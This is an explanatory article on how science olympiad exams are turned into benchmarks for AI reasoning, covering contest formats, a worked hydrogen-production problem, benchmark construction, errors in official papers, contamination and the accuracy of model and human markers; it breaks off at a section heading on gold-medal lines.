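# Chemistry and Science Olympiad Problems as Tests of AI Reasoning

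## What are science olympiads, and why are their exams used to test AI?

Science olympiads are yearly contests in which secondary-school students sit long, hard exams in a single subject. Each country picks a small team through national rounds and sends it to an international final, where the students compete individually for medals. The chemistry, physics and biology finals each have a written theory paper and a laboratory practical. Since early 2024, several research groups have given theory papers to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compared the answers with the official solutions. They want to measure how well the models reason about science rather than how much they can recall.

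### How the contests work

The International Chemistry Olympiad (IChO) takes place every July in one of the participating countries. The 2026 contest in Tashkent drew 363 students from 92 countries and territories, according to the Singapore Ministry of Education (2026). Under IChO regulations, a team normally has four students, all under 20 and none yet at university. They take a practical exam worth 40 points and, after at least a day's rest, a theory exam worth 60. The top 10 to 12% of contestants win gold, the next 20 to 22% silver and the next 30 to 32% bronze, so most contestants win a medal. The questions are still hard, and the mean theory score in 2026 was 20.17 out of 60, according to the International Chemistry Olympiad's *Protocol of the Scientific Committee on the Final Results* (2026).

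Experts from the host country write the problems, the solutions and the marking scheme, which is the official list of steps and results that earn points. They work from a published syllabus but may add up to six theoretical topics from outside it if they warn students in advance. They do this in January by releasing at least 25 theoretical and five practical preparatory problems. The organisers' timetable in the American Chemical Society's *44th International Chemistry Olympiad* calls for both exams to be final and tested by May. Shortly before the contest, five to ten outside volunteers sit a mock exam. The International Jury, made up of one head mentor from each country, then reviews the problems and marking scheme and votes on changes. IChO 2020's *Guidelines for Mentors* warns newcomers that these meetings "can be very arduous and lengthy". After the exam, the problem writers and the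 students' own mentors mark every script separately and settle their differences.

The physics and biology olympiads, IPhO and IBO, follow the same broad plan. At IPhO the host again writes the problems, and under the statutes of the International Physics Olympiad a board of team leaders can change or reject them. *France hosts 55th International Physics Olympiad* (Chandler, 2025) reports that students in 2025 calculated the mass distribution of the Milky Way, modelled a clock that runs on changes in air pressure and studied the bubbles in champagne. Despite this review, the first theory question contained an error. An American contestant found it and left the question unanswered, and the organisers gave him full credit.

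The biology olympiad differs more in its format. The International Biology Olympiad's *Participation* page describes an exam with about 100 theory tasks, mostly closed questions such as sets of true-or-false statements, and no syllabus. More than 300 students from 78 countries took part in the 2026 final in Vilnius, according to Vilnius University's *The 37th International Biology Olympiad (IBO 2026) concludes in Vilnius* (2026).

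National contests select students for these finals, and some also supply questions for testing AI. The American Chemical Society's *U.S. National Chemistry Olympiad* page describes the four tiers of the US National Chemistry Olympiad (USNCO): a local exam in March, a national exam in April for more than 1,000 students, a two-week study camp for the top 20, and the international final for four of those 20.

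| Exam | Theory | Practical |
|---|---|---|
| IChO | One paper of 4–5 hours, 60 points | 4–5 hours, at least two tasks, 40 points |
| IPhO | Three problems in 5 hours, 30 points | One or two experiments in 5 hours, 20 points |
| IBO | About 100 tasks, typically in two 3-hour sessions | Typically four labs of 1.5 hours, with the same weight as theory |
| USNCO national exam | 60 multiple-choice questions in 90 minutes, then 8 written problems in 105 minutes | Two lab problems in 90 minutes |

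Nearly all of this material eventually becomes public. The IChO 2025 website set aside a page for the official English problems and solutions and the delegations' translations, to be posted after the contest ended in July. A free archive in Bratislava holds older chemistry papers, and its latest volume is the IChO International Information Centre's *The Competition Problems from the International Chemistry Olympiads, Volume 5* (2026). The IChO's first fifty years produced 362 theoretical and 125 practical problems. IPhO hosts must publish their proceedings online within a year, and the International Biology Olympiad's *The IBO info center* offers a database of past papers. According to the American Association of Chemistry Teachers' *USNCO What Is It and How Can It Help My Students*, teachers preparing students for the American contest can find every part of earlier local and national exams.

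### One problem from start to finish

Problem 2 of the theory paper at the 2019 IChO in Paris is short by olympiad standards. It has ten parts about ways of making hydrogen from water.

The student first writes the reaction for one molecule of water, H₂O → H₂ + ½ O₂, and then has to show by calculation whether it can run unaided at 298 K (25 °C). A small table supplies the data. The enthalpy change, which is the heat the reaction takes in, comes to 285.8 kJ per mole, and the entropy change to 163.3 J per mole per kelvin. Together they give the Gibbs energy change:

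ΔG° = ΔH° − TΔS° = 285.8 − 298 × 0.1633 = 237.1 kJ per mole

The value is positive, so the reaction needs energy from outside.

In part 3, students write the reactions at the two electrodes of an electrolysis cell, and in part 4 they convert the Gibbs energy into a voltage. Two electrons pass for each molecule of hydrogen, and a mole of electrons carries 96,485 coulombs, so the minimum voltage is 237,100 / (2 × 96,485) = 1.229 V. Real cells need a higher voltage. A cell with an iron oxide anode needs 1.9 V, so the answer to part 5 is an efficiency of 1.229 / 1.9, or 65%.

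The next three parts cover semiconductors that split water directly when light falls on them, and require the student to read figures. For example, only light with a wavelength below 413 nm can activate titanium dioxide, and a graph of the solar spectrum shows that only about 1% of the sun's photons have wavelengths that short. A second diagram shows which materials can serve as both electrodes, and the best of these is cadmium sulfide.

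In part 9, a tiny electrode produces 0.37 cm³ of hydrogen during an hour of simulated sunlight. The gas stores 3.6 J, calculated from the same 237.1 kJ/mol as before, and the light delivered 58 J, so the efficiency is 6.2%. In part 10, the student compares this with using a 20% efficient solar panel to drive the electrolysis cell from part 5. This indirect method is more efficient, at 0.65 × 0.20 = 13%.

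Parts 4, 5, 9 and 10 therefore all depend on one number from part 2. If a student forgets to halve the entropy of oxygen, she gets a Gibbs energy of 206.6 kJ, a voltage of 1.07 V and, in part 5, an efficiency of 56%. All three are wrong because of that one mistake. The IChO regulations call for "consequential marking", which means she loses points for the mistake only once and can still earn points for doing the later steps correctly.

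The archive's editors removed the point values from the solutions, but traces of this practice remain. In part 5, the key also gives 63%, the result for anyone who worked from 1.200 V, and a student who couldn't solve part 9 could continue with an assumed value of 10%. The archived solution also wrongly gives 0.75 × 0.20 as 12% instead of 15%. A human marker would probably notice this error, but a program that marks answers against the key would not.

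### What AI researchers see in them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Many science benchmarks use multiple-choice or short-answer questions because a computer can mark them easily. In *ScienceArena*, a benchmark built from thirteen recent olympiads, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that these formats cannot fully test long derivations, the reading of diagrams and molecular structures, or consistency from one step to the next. The water problem supports their argument. Its last part ends with a choice of three boxes, so a guess will be right a third of the time, while the nine earlier parts are much harder to answer by guessing.

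Researchers use olympiad exams because specialists have already written the questions, and the official solutions and marking schemes allow partial credit for a sound method that ends in a wrong number. Human scores are also available, so a model's 40 points out of 60 can be compared with the scores of several hundred gifted teenagers who sat the same paper. The comparison covers only theory, since a language model cannot carry out the practical experiments. IChO itself was theory-only from 2020 to 2022, when it dropped its practical exam and held the theory exam remotely because of the pandemic.

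Olympiad papers are easy to collect because they are published, but publication also creates their main weakness as a test. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, where old olympiad problems appear with their solutions. Contamination is the presence of test problems, their solutions or close copies of either in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall an answer that it appears to work out, in which case its score overstates its ability to solve new problems.

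Benchmarks also become less useful when they reach saturation, meaning that the best models score so close to the top that their scores no longer show which is better. A saturated benchmark may still identify weak models.

### The first collections

*OlympiadBench* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2024) drew on olympiads in February 2024, amid concern that existing tests were becoming too easy for AI models. With suitable prompting, OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached 97.0% on GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, and 84.3% on MATH, a set of competition questions. The team, based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gathered 8,476 harder problems, with 6,142 in mathematics, 2,334 in physics and none in chemistry. Despite the name, only 34% of the problems are at competition level, while the other 66% are at the level of the Chinese college entrance exam.

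A program marked the answers by comparing numbers within a set tolerance and using algebra software to check whether two formulas were equivalent. It could not judge proofs, so the main scores exclude them. The best model, GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, scored 17.97% overall, 21.70% in mathematics and 10.74% in physics.

He and colleagues noticed that questions in olympiad physics build on one another, and called them "progressive problems". For the later questions in each set, they stored the earlier questions and their answers as context, whereas a student taking the exam has only her own earlier answers. To limit contamination, they took the problems from PDF files on official websites, reasoning that such files were less likely to be in the training data. This is a modest safeguard, since a developer can convert PDFs just as easily.

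Four months later, *OlympicArena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) assembled 11,163 problems from 62 competitions in seven subjects, adding chemistry, biology, astronomy, geography and computer science to the original two. About 30 science and engineering students extracted the questions from the converted exam papers. A rule-based program graded fixed answers, and GPT-4V graded the kinds that rules handle badly, such as chemical equations.

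GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest model at the time, scored highest, with 39.97% overall. It scored 28.67% in mathematics and 29.71% in physics, so the other subjects must have raised its average. Models with openly available weights struggled to reach 20%. Both the questions and the leading model had changed since OlympiadBench, so the rise from 18% to 40% doesn't measure four months' progress. Both benchmarks also used past papers that were already public, although Huang and colleagues' own leakage test found very few affected problems.

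GPT-4V also scored the individual steps of solutions to 96 sampled problems. Most models got some steps right even when their final answer was wrong. An olympiad marker would have given points for those steps, but a score based on final answers gave none.

GPQA, a multiple-choice science benchmark, is the clearest example of how fast a hard test can become an easy one. PhD-level experts wrote its questions to be "Google-proof", meaning that a web search should not be enough to answer them. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that when GPQA appeared in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39% and human experts 70%. In late 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 92%. Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, the maker of both models, concluded that the field needed a new generation of science benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues, citing both saturation and contamination, built their new benchmark from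 thirteen olympiad exams, twelve of them from 2025 and 2026.

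## How is an official exam turned into a benchmark?

Olympiad hosts publish their exams as PDF files for people to read. Before a program can give the questions to a model and grade its answers, someone has to separate each question from its answer, attach the right figures and point values, and decide what a model should do when the answer is a drawing. Each of these choices can raise or lower the model's score.

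### From PDF to record

Zhao and colleagues prepared the exams in ScienceArena in five stages. A curator first collected the official problems, figures, answers, solutions and marking schemes. The team used text-recognition software and multimodal models, which take images as well as text, to extract the content of the pages. They sorted it into records with fixed fields, such as the question, official answer, marking scheme, maximum score and release date. Olympiad medallists checked these records against the originals to make sure nothing was missing, each figure was with the right question and the points added up. The team then exported one record for each part of a problem and kept the parts linked in their original order. The nine problems of the 2026 IChO theory paper became 68 records, and the three IPhO problems became 23.

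| Exam | Subject | Papers public since | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPhO 2025 | Physics | July 2025 | 30 |
| IPhO 2026 | Physics | July 2026 | 30 |
| Asian Physics Olympiad (APhO) 2025 | Physics | May 2025 | 30 |
| European Physics Olympiad (EuPhO) 2025 | Physics | June 2025 | 30 |
| Nordic-Baltic Physics Olympiad (NBPhO) 2026 | Physics | April 2026 | 72 |
| USA Physics Olympiad (USAPhO) 2026 | Physics | May 2026 | 150 |
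| Chinese Physics Olympiad (CPhO) 2025 | Physics | October 2025 | 320 |
| IChO 2025 | Chemistry | July 2025 | 60 |
| IChO 2026 | Chemistry | July 2026 | 60 |
| Indian National Chemistry Olympiad (INChO) 2026 | Chemistry | January 2026 | 106 |
| USNCO 2025 | Chemistry | June 2025 | 100 |
| Chinese Chemistry Olympiad (CChO) 2025 | Chemistry | October 2025 | 100 |
| IBO 2023 | Biology | August 2025 | 453 |

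The medallists checked that the records matched the official papers. This catches copying errors but can miss mistakes in the official solutions. For example, the wrong 12% at the end of the 2019 water problem would count as a faithful copy.

Some models accept only text, so benchmark developers must also decide how to present figures. For nine of the thirteen exams, Zhao and colleagues gave every model text alone, with written descriptions in place of the figures. They instructed the model that converted the exam papers to describe any necessary figure fully enough for a solver that could not see it. But that model's input also included the official answer, solution and marking scheme, so its descriptions could have drawn attention to the detail a solver was supposed to find.

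The team removed this risk for the four exams from IPhO, IChO, NBPhO and USAPhO 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote those descriptions from the question pages alone, and people reviewed them. Text-only models received the descriptions, while the others received images of the original pages.

To measure how much information is lost when a description replaces a figure, Zhao and colleagues tested 12 multimodal models on 12 exam parts that depend on a figure, four each from IPhO 2025, IChO 2025 and IBO 2023. Each model answered every part under three conditions, with the original image, with a carefully checked description instead, and with neither. AI models marked the physics and chemistry answers, and a program checked the biology answers against the answer key.

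| Subject | Original image | Written description | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 78.8% | 81.6% | 55.5% |
| Chemistry | 53.7% | 48.7% | 17.7% |
| Biology | 85.8% | 85.0% | 76.5% |

In physics and biology, the difference in scores between using an image and using a description was small enough to be chance. In chemistry, scores were about 5 points higher with the image (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 9.6). Four questions per subject is a small sample, but the chemistry result makes sense because a written description can easily fail to capture the exact arrangement of atoms in a molecule.

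### Turning drawings into text

Chemistry is the hardest subject to convert because many of its answers are drawings, whereas a physics answer is usually a number or a formula, which a model can type. In the IChO 2025 theory paper, 17 of the 59 separately marked parts require the student to construct a molecule's structure. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *ChemLabs on ChemO*, turned all nine problems of that paper into a benchmark called ChemO. They rewrote the questions so that the answers are text, a method they call "assessment-equivalent reformulation", meaning that the new question should test the same skill as the old one. They had considered letting models draw by writing graphics code, but the drawings contained many errors and a program could not check them reliably.

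Part 1.1 is a simple case. In IChO's *Theory Exam* (2025), it reads "Draw the structures of i-Cy, A, and B." Here i-Cy is isocaryophyllene, a C₁₅H₂₄ compound found in oregano and cloves. In ChemO, the model instead outputs a SMILES string for each compound, which represents its structure as a line of text. For example, butanone, a common solvent, is CC(=O)CC. Each letter stands for an atom, the equals sign is a double bond, and the brackets hold a branch off the main chain. Most hydrogen atoms are omitted. Matching digits after two atoms show that they bond to close a ring.

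One molecule can have many correct strings. CCC(C)=O is also butanone, so a program cannot just compare the characters. It rebuilds each string as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines between them. It then checks whether every atom in the model's answer can be paired with an atom of the same element in the official answer so that all the bonds match. If so, the two strings describe the same molecule.

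Asking for a SMILES string instead of a drawing preserves much of the original task, because the model still has to work out the structure from the reactions. Writing the answer is harder in one respect, because one misplaced digit in a SMILES string produces a different molecule, and that error is harder to spot than a ring drawn too small.

Exact matching is also stricter than human marking. IChO's *Theory Marking Scheme* (2025) gives 3 points for isocaryophyllene and deducts only one if a carbon atom is missing from the ring. A wrong structure for compound B still earns the full 2 points if it follows from the student's wrong isocaryophyllene. Xu and colleagues also converted the official deductions into marking rules, but their worked example of a SMILES question gives either full marks or none. A graph comparison shows only that two molecules differ, so the marker needs further rules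 to decide how many points to deduct.

Part 1.2 changed more. Students had to circle the stereocentres in compound C and label each one R or S. A stereocentre in this molecule is a carbon atom with four different groups attached, which can be arranged in two mirror-image ways. Circles drawn on an image are hard to grade by program, so Xu and colleagues supplied a SMILES string alongside the picture. The model numbers the carbon atoms from left to right and gives answers such as "C-1: R". In SMILES, most carbon atoms appear as a plain C, but the symbols @ and @@ mark stereocentres. ChemO's string for compound C has 15 carbon atoms, and the three with an @ or @@ are numbers 1, 6 and 7, the same three that students had to find. The official scheme gives half a point for each correct circle and half a point for each correct label, so half of the points are for finding stereocentres that the string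 already marks. The model still has to count the carbon atoms to number them, and it can make counting errors that have nothing to do with chemistry.

The R and S labels take more work to assign. A chemist ranks the four groups around the carbon, mainly by atomic number, and pictures the molecule with the lowest-ranked group pointing away. If the other three run clockwise from highest to lowest, the label is R, and if they run anticlockwise, it is S. The symbols @@ and @ also mean clockwise and anticlockwise, but they describe the order in which the string lists the other three groups, viewed from the first one listed. Rewriting the string can change the symbol without changing the molecule, so @@ does not always mean R.

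In ChemO's string, however, carbons 1 and 7 have @@ and are R, while carbon 6 has @ and is S. A model that wrongly treated @@ as R and @ as S would get all three labels right.

ChemO also changes how much each problem counts. At the IChO, the organisers convert each problem's points to a fixed share of the exam. Problem 3, on lantern-shaped palladium compounds, has 111 points and Problem 5, on desalination, has 16, but their official weights are 7.5 and 6.5 of the theory paper's 60 marks. Xu and colleagues added up the raw points instead. Problem 3 therefore counts for 29% of a ChemO score, more than twice its official 12.5%, and Problem 5 counts for 4% instead of 11%.

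Some of the stored answers are wrong too, although IDEA-AI4S's *ChemO Dataset*, the download page from the team's institute, describes the release as following "meticulous proofreading". In part 1.6, where students draw compounds I, J and K for 8 points, the public data give J the same string as compound B from part 1.1, but J must contain oxygen and B contains only carbon and hydrogen. The stored structures for I and K both have a double bond that the first reaction removes. The official scheme deducts 2 of the 3 points for compound I for this mistake. A model that worked out these structures correctly would be marked wrong if its answers had to match the stored strings exactly.

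The name "assessment-equivalent" fits the 18 calculation questions, which needed little change. It is roughly right for the structure questions, as long as the marking keeps the official partial credit, but it does not fit part 1.2. Xu and colleagues had chemistry education experts check the new questions, but they describe no trial in which the same people or models answered both versions.

ScienceArena uses a looser solution, in which the model is asked to describe a structure completely enough for someone to check it, and a judge compares the description with the official drawing. This avoids giving away the stereocentres, but ordinary prose can be ambiguous. When medallists marked such answers to the IChO 2025 paper, they often gave a vague description zero because they could not tell which molecule it described.

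Reading drawings and producing them are separate difficulties. To separate them, Xu and colleagues made an optional version of ChemO that supplies the molecules and reaction schemes in the figures as structured text. All four models they tested scored higher on this version.

### Whole problems, single parts and translations

How a program presents the same questions affects the result. Zhao and colleagues compared two methods on the 2025 IPhO, IChO, CChO and CPhO. In one, the model received a whole problem and wrote a single long solution. In the other, it answered one part at a time and could see the earlier parts and its own answers to them. Zhao and colleagues did not correct those answers, whereas OlympiadBench supplied the correct ones.

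Scores were higher with the part-by-part method in all 16 comparisons. Each cell below gives the score for whole problems, followed by the score for single parts. A model judge marked the answers, and all four tested models were released after the exams.

| Model | IPhO (of 30) | IChO (of 60) | CChO (of 100) | CPhO (of 320) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.84 → 25.67 | 45.52 → 48.43 | 52.87 → 57.12 | 234.1 → 271.6 |
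| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.19 → 27.30 | 42.02 → 46.45 | 50.94 → 57.44 | 242.4 → 302.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.80 → 25.63 | 33.52 → 33.98 | 39.48 → 46.59 | 285.6 → 289.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.90 → 22.73 | 31.15 → 41.68 | 36.45 → 49.61 | 251.0 → 273.0 |

The gains range from under 1% of the full score for GPT-5.5 on the IChO (0.46 points) to almost 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the CPhO (59.7 points). Some are too small to mean much on their own, because scores also vary between runs. On IPhO 2025, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 27.30 in this comparison and 29.45 in ScienceArena's main results, which also use the part-by-part method. GPT-5.5 got 25.63 and 22.08. The part-by-part method won all 16 comparisons, which is stronger evidence than the sizes of the gains. If the method made no difference and the comparisons were independent, this would happen about once in 65,000 tries. The comparisons are not fully independent,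 since they share models and exams, but luck is still an unlikely explanation.

Zhao and colleagues think the part-by-part method helps because the model can concentrate on one part at a time. It cannot fix a solution that starts from the wrong physical picture, since the mistake stays in view and affects everything after it. For comparing models with students, the whole-problem method is closer to the real exam, in which contestants can read ahead and decide how to divide their time. A part-by-part score measures how well a model does when someone else has organised the work.

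Translation can matter as much as presentation. *Physics-R1* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 59 problems from the Estonian Physics Olympiad, once in the original Estonian and once in English. Under strict marking of the final answer, the model solved 18 problems in Estonian (30.5%) and 8 in English (13.6%). It solved 13 problems only in Estonian and 3 only in English. If language made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The English versions may have lost information, or the model may have seen the Estonian originals in training. The scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but they show that a translated exam is not necessarily equivalent to the original.

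### Errors in the official IPhO papers

*Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Yichen Huang, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how to prepare figures. Huang's agent is a program that calls Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview many times to solve and check each part of the exam. Human markers gave it 30 out of 30 in all five runs. The model came out in February 2026, seven months after the exam, so the problems may have been in its training data.

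The three IPhO problems average about five pages and five figures each. Huang copied out the text by hand because automatic text recognition often makes mistakes. He took high-resolution snapshots of the figures and cropped out the empty background. Gemini converts every image into a fixed number of tokens, the units of data that a language model processes, so blank space leaves fewer tokens for the figure itself. For the same reason, he split two-panel figures into separate images, which doubled the number of tokens for the same content. He placed each figure just before the paragraph that first mentions it, as Google recommends.

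Huang also added material from the answer sheets. In one part of Problem 2, students complete a table that appears only on the answer sheet, so he included it to give the model something to fill in. He left out answer-sheet figures when the question was complete without them. He did not test how much each step helped. He expected any single step to have a small effect, visible only over many runs that people would have to mark.

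Before running the agent, Huang used Gemini to look for mistakes in the official papers and confirmed by hand that it had found three. Two are in the figures of Problem 1, which is about galaxies. The third is an algebra error in the official solution to Problem 3, though the final number is correct.

One of the faulty figures is a graph of radio signals from three sources of hydrogen in the Milky Way. The official paper and solution, IPhO's *Hydrogen and galaxies*, show how students should turn these signals into distances from the galactic centre. The sources are assumed to orbit the centre at the same speed as the Sun, 220 km/s, and the telescope points 30° away from the centre. If R is the distance of a source from the centre and R☉ is the Sun's, the source moves away from the Sun at a speed of

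v = 220 × (R☉/R − 1) × sin 30° km/s

For a source closer to the centre than the Sun, R☉/R is greater than 1 and v is positive, so the source is moving away. The Doppler effect should then lower the frequency of its signal below hydrogen's usual 1,420 MHz. But the graph shows all three peaks at higher frequencies, by 0.03, 0.15 and 0.26 MHz, which would mean the sources are approaching.

The official solution treats them as moving away. For the third peak, the shift of 0.26 MHz corresponds to a speed of 54.9 km/s, and the solution gives

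R = R☉ / (1 + 54.9/110) = 0.67 R☉

A student who noticed the direction of the shift would use a minus sign:

R = R☉ / (1 − 54.9/110) = 2.00 R☉

A student who trusted the graph would place one source at twice the Sun's distance from the centre instead of two-thirds of it. The other two sources would move from 0.95 and 0.78 to 1.06 and 1.40 times the Sun's distance. She could lose up to 0.7 of the paper's 30 points, for the speeds, the distances and a drawing based on them. Another figure in the problem shows a source inside the Sun's orbit, so a student might guess what was intended. Huang corrected the graph by reversing the label on its horizontal axis.

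The other faulty figure shows how orbital speed changes with distance in a galaxy whose mass is almost all in its central bulge. Outside the bulge, the mass inside an orbit is M = v²r/G, where v is the speed, r the distance and G the gravitational constant. This mass should stay constant as r grows, so the speed should fall as 1/√r. The curve in the exam falls faster, which would require some of the outer matter to have negative mass. Students therefore get different answers depending on where they read the curve. The official value is about 900 million solar masses, with a tolerance of 25%. An accurate reading close to the bulge gives a result above that range. Huang accepted the result of any accurate reading taken beyond the curve's peak.

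He found no public mention of any of these errors, including in earlier tests of AI models on the same exam. One may be the error the American contestant noticed in the first theory problem. Huang's perfect scores are for the corrected exam, so they are not strictly comparable with results from the original.

Faults like these are common in physics benchmarks. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) took 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, which range from undergraduate exercises to olympiad-level problems. Physicists, mostly from Yale University, reviewed the 152 questions on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. They attributed only four of these failures to the model and the other 148 to faults in the question, the official answer or the marking program.

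The reviewers discarded 57 of the 300 questions as flawed, and others may be flawed too. They did not examine questions where the model's answer had matched the key at least once, so they would have missed any of these where the key was wrong.

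## How are the answers marked, and what does a "gold medal" score mean?

Even with a correct answer key, a model's score depends on who or what marks its answers. *HIPHO* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 13 physics exams from 2024 and 2025, had a human expert and two model judges mark the same two scripts from the 2024 IPhO theory paper. Model judges are language models that mark another model's answers against the official solution. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, both released after the exam, produced one script each. The maximum was 29.3 points, because the team left out anything that required a drawing.

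| Marker | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 24.8 | 18.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, step by step | 24.6 | 18.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, final answers only | 18.8 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 18.9 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o, final answers only | 19.2 | 11.1 |

### Final answers and partial credit

For the final-answer score, a program first compares the model's answer with the key. If they don't match, the judge decides whether they are equivalent, so 256/55 still counts as 4.65. For the step score, the judge goes through the official marking scheme line by line and awards points for each line.

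Counting only final answers lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score by a third compared with human marking. The choice of judge mattered about as much. GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, gave scores 4 to 6 points lower than the expert's, even when marking step by step.

Gemini 2.5 Flash came within half a point of the expert on both totals, but its marks for separate parts of the exam were less accurate. On one part of Problem 1 it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 6.0 points where the expert gave 4.4, and on one part of Problem 3 it gave 2.8 instead of 3.8. Across all six parts the disagreements add up to 3.8 points, but the marks that were too high nearly cancel those that were too low. The totals support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the judge is close to human marking, while the marks for separate parts support Huang, who cites the same comparison as evidence that the judge is not accurate enough. With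 only two scripts, it is hard to know whether the errors would also nearly cancel on others.

For each question, HiPhO's published scores use the higher of the final-answer score and the step score. If a model makes two sign errors that cancel and reaches the right number on a 1-point question, a step-by-step marker might award 0.4, but under this rule the model gets the full point. Yu and colleagues say this follows human convention, in which a correct final answer earns full credit and a wrong one can still earn points for its steps. Huang objects that the rule inflates scores whenever a model reaches a correct answer through faulty reasoning, which he says happens often in mathematics and could happen in physics too.

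The rule also treats the judge's mistakes unevenly. An unfairly low step score has no effect if the final answer is right, but an unfairly high one still counts if the answer is wrong.

The comparison with the human expert doesn't settle the dispute, because it lists the two kinds of score separately. Taking the higher score in each of the six parts would give Gemini 2.5 Pro 25.1 points, 0.3 above the total the expert gave it, and Claude Sonnet 4 18.3 points, 0.4 below its total from the expert. Taking the higher score on each question instead could raise these totals but not lower them, so the inflation could be small or large.

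Another difficulty with exact matching in chemistry is that official marking schemes can give no points for a partly correct answer. Part 1.9 of the 2025 theory paper asks students to circle five carbon atoms. IChO's marking scheme gives 2 points for all five, 1 point for four, and nothing if two or more are wrong or missing, so a model that finds three atoms scores the same as one that finds none. For ChemO, Xu and colleagues therefore asked a model judge to rate how similar each answer was to the official solution on a scale from 0 to 1. They report this rating beside the points and don't count it in the total.

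### Human markers make choices too

Huang marked his agent system's solutions to IPhO 2025 by hand, and he says where he used his own judgement. He gave the points for a drawing if a student could reproduce it from the agent's description. He overlooked small missing steps that an expert could easily fill in, and he accepted methods that differ from the official one if an expert could verify them without filling any gaps.

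One of Huang's marking choices affects the perfect scores. Part D.4 of Problem 1 asks for the orbital speed at every distance from the centre of a galaxy. The official scheme reserves 0.1 points for the behaviour very far from the centre and 0.1 for the behaviour very close to it, though the question asks for neither. Some of the agent's solutions omit them, and Huang deducted nothing. A marker who followed the scheme strictly would have given those solutions 29.8 or 29.9 instead of 30.

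Different teams' human-marked scores can be much further apart. In *Physics Supernova*, Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro five times on IPhO 2025, and their experts gave it an average of 21.4 points out of 30. For ScienceArena, olympiad medallists gave the same model 24.1. The model came out before the exam problems were published. The teams prepared the questions differently and worked from different answers, so the 2.7-point gap doesn't measure disagreement between markers, but it does show that a single score can establish little, even when experts do the marking.

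### Checking model judges against medallists

Medallists cannot mark every new model's answers, so Zhao and colleagues used them to calibrate an automatic marking system for ScienceArena. They recruited two physics olympiad gold medallists who had placed in the world top ten and two chemistry gold medallists from the top 30 in their country. Each pair marked five models' answers to the 2025 IPhO or IChO and agreed on every score. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, GLM 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 235B.

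The automatic judge receives the question, the official solution, the marking scheme and the model's answer. Its instructions are to mark strictly, give credit only for what the answer explicitly states, and apply consequential marking only if the earlier wrong result is specific and makes sense. It returns the points for each step and the evidence for them, and a program checks that the total is possible.

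Zhao and colleagues tested two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both came within one point of the medallists' total for all five models on both exams. The marks for individual parts were less exact:

| Judge | Exam | Marks compared | Average error, as a share of the available points | Correlation with medallists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | IPhO 2025 | 200 | 9.2% | 0.83 |
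| Gemini 3.5 Flash | IPhO 2025 | 200 | 9.7% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | IChO 2025 | 324 | 7.5% | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | IChO 2025 | 324 | 13.8% | 0.87 |

In physics, Gemini 3.1 Pro was off by an average of 0.066 points on each of the 40 marks for each model. That adds up to about 2.6 points of disagreement per paper, so the totals agree to within one point partly because generous and harsh marks cancel. The high correlations show that the judge also usually gives more points to the answers that the medallists preferred.

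The one-point margin probably makes the judge look somewhat more accurate than it is. Zhao and colleagues reached it only after they built the medallists' reasoning into the system and added rules for known problems, such as chemistry answers that look alike. They don't report a second test on newly marked answers. Human marks also cover only two of the 12 physics and chemistry exams that the judge marks. Each pair of medallists agreed on their scores together, so there is no record of how far two experts would have differed on their own. If they would also have differed by one point, the judge is as good as an expert.

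### Judges from other companies

Both calibrated judges are Gemini models, as are some of the models being tested. A judge might favour answers written in its own style, or two related judges might miss the same errors. To investigate, Zhao and colleagues had six judges mark one set of answers by Gemini 3.5 Flash to the 2026 IPhO and IChO, three times each. Four judges received the original pages, while the last two in the table received text descriptions of the figures.

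| Judge | IPhO 2026 (of 30) | IChO 2026 (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.75 | 56.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.75 | 56.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.08 | 56.74 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.25 | 57.10 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 27.75 | 54.44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.08 | 54.76 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most generous marker of its own physics answers, but in chemistry it was the strictest of the four judges that saw the pages, so there is no consistent sign of favouritism. Each judge was also fairly consistent, giving 90% to 97% of the parts the same mark all three times.

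This is reassuring about the choice of judge, but all the answers came from one strong model, which left little room for disagreement, and no human marked them. In a smaller test, Zhao and colleagues compared the marks of four model judges with those of the medallists on 50 IChO answers about molecular structure. The four judges gave at least half a point too much on 5, 8, 9 and 21 of the answers. Model judges are least trustworthy on questions like these, which make chemistry different from physics.

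Models also give different answers each time they take an exam. Zhao and colleagues repeated the whole process on the 2026 papers for three models released before the exams, generating new answers and marking them again with Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5 scored 29.75 on the IPhO every time, and its IChO scores stayed within 1.5 points. Claude Opus 4.7 varied by 2.5 points on the IPhO and by almost 5 on the IChO, where it averaged 46.45. Differences of this size can easily change which medal a model receives.

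### Several gold lines for one physics exam

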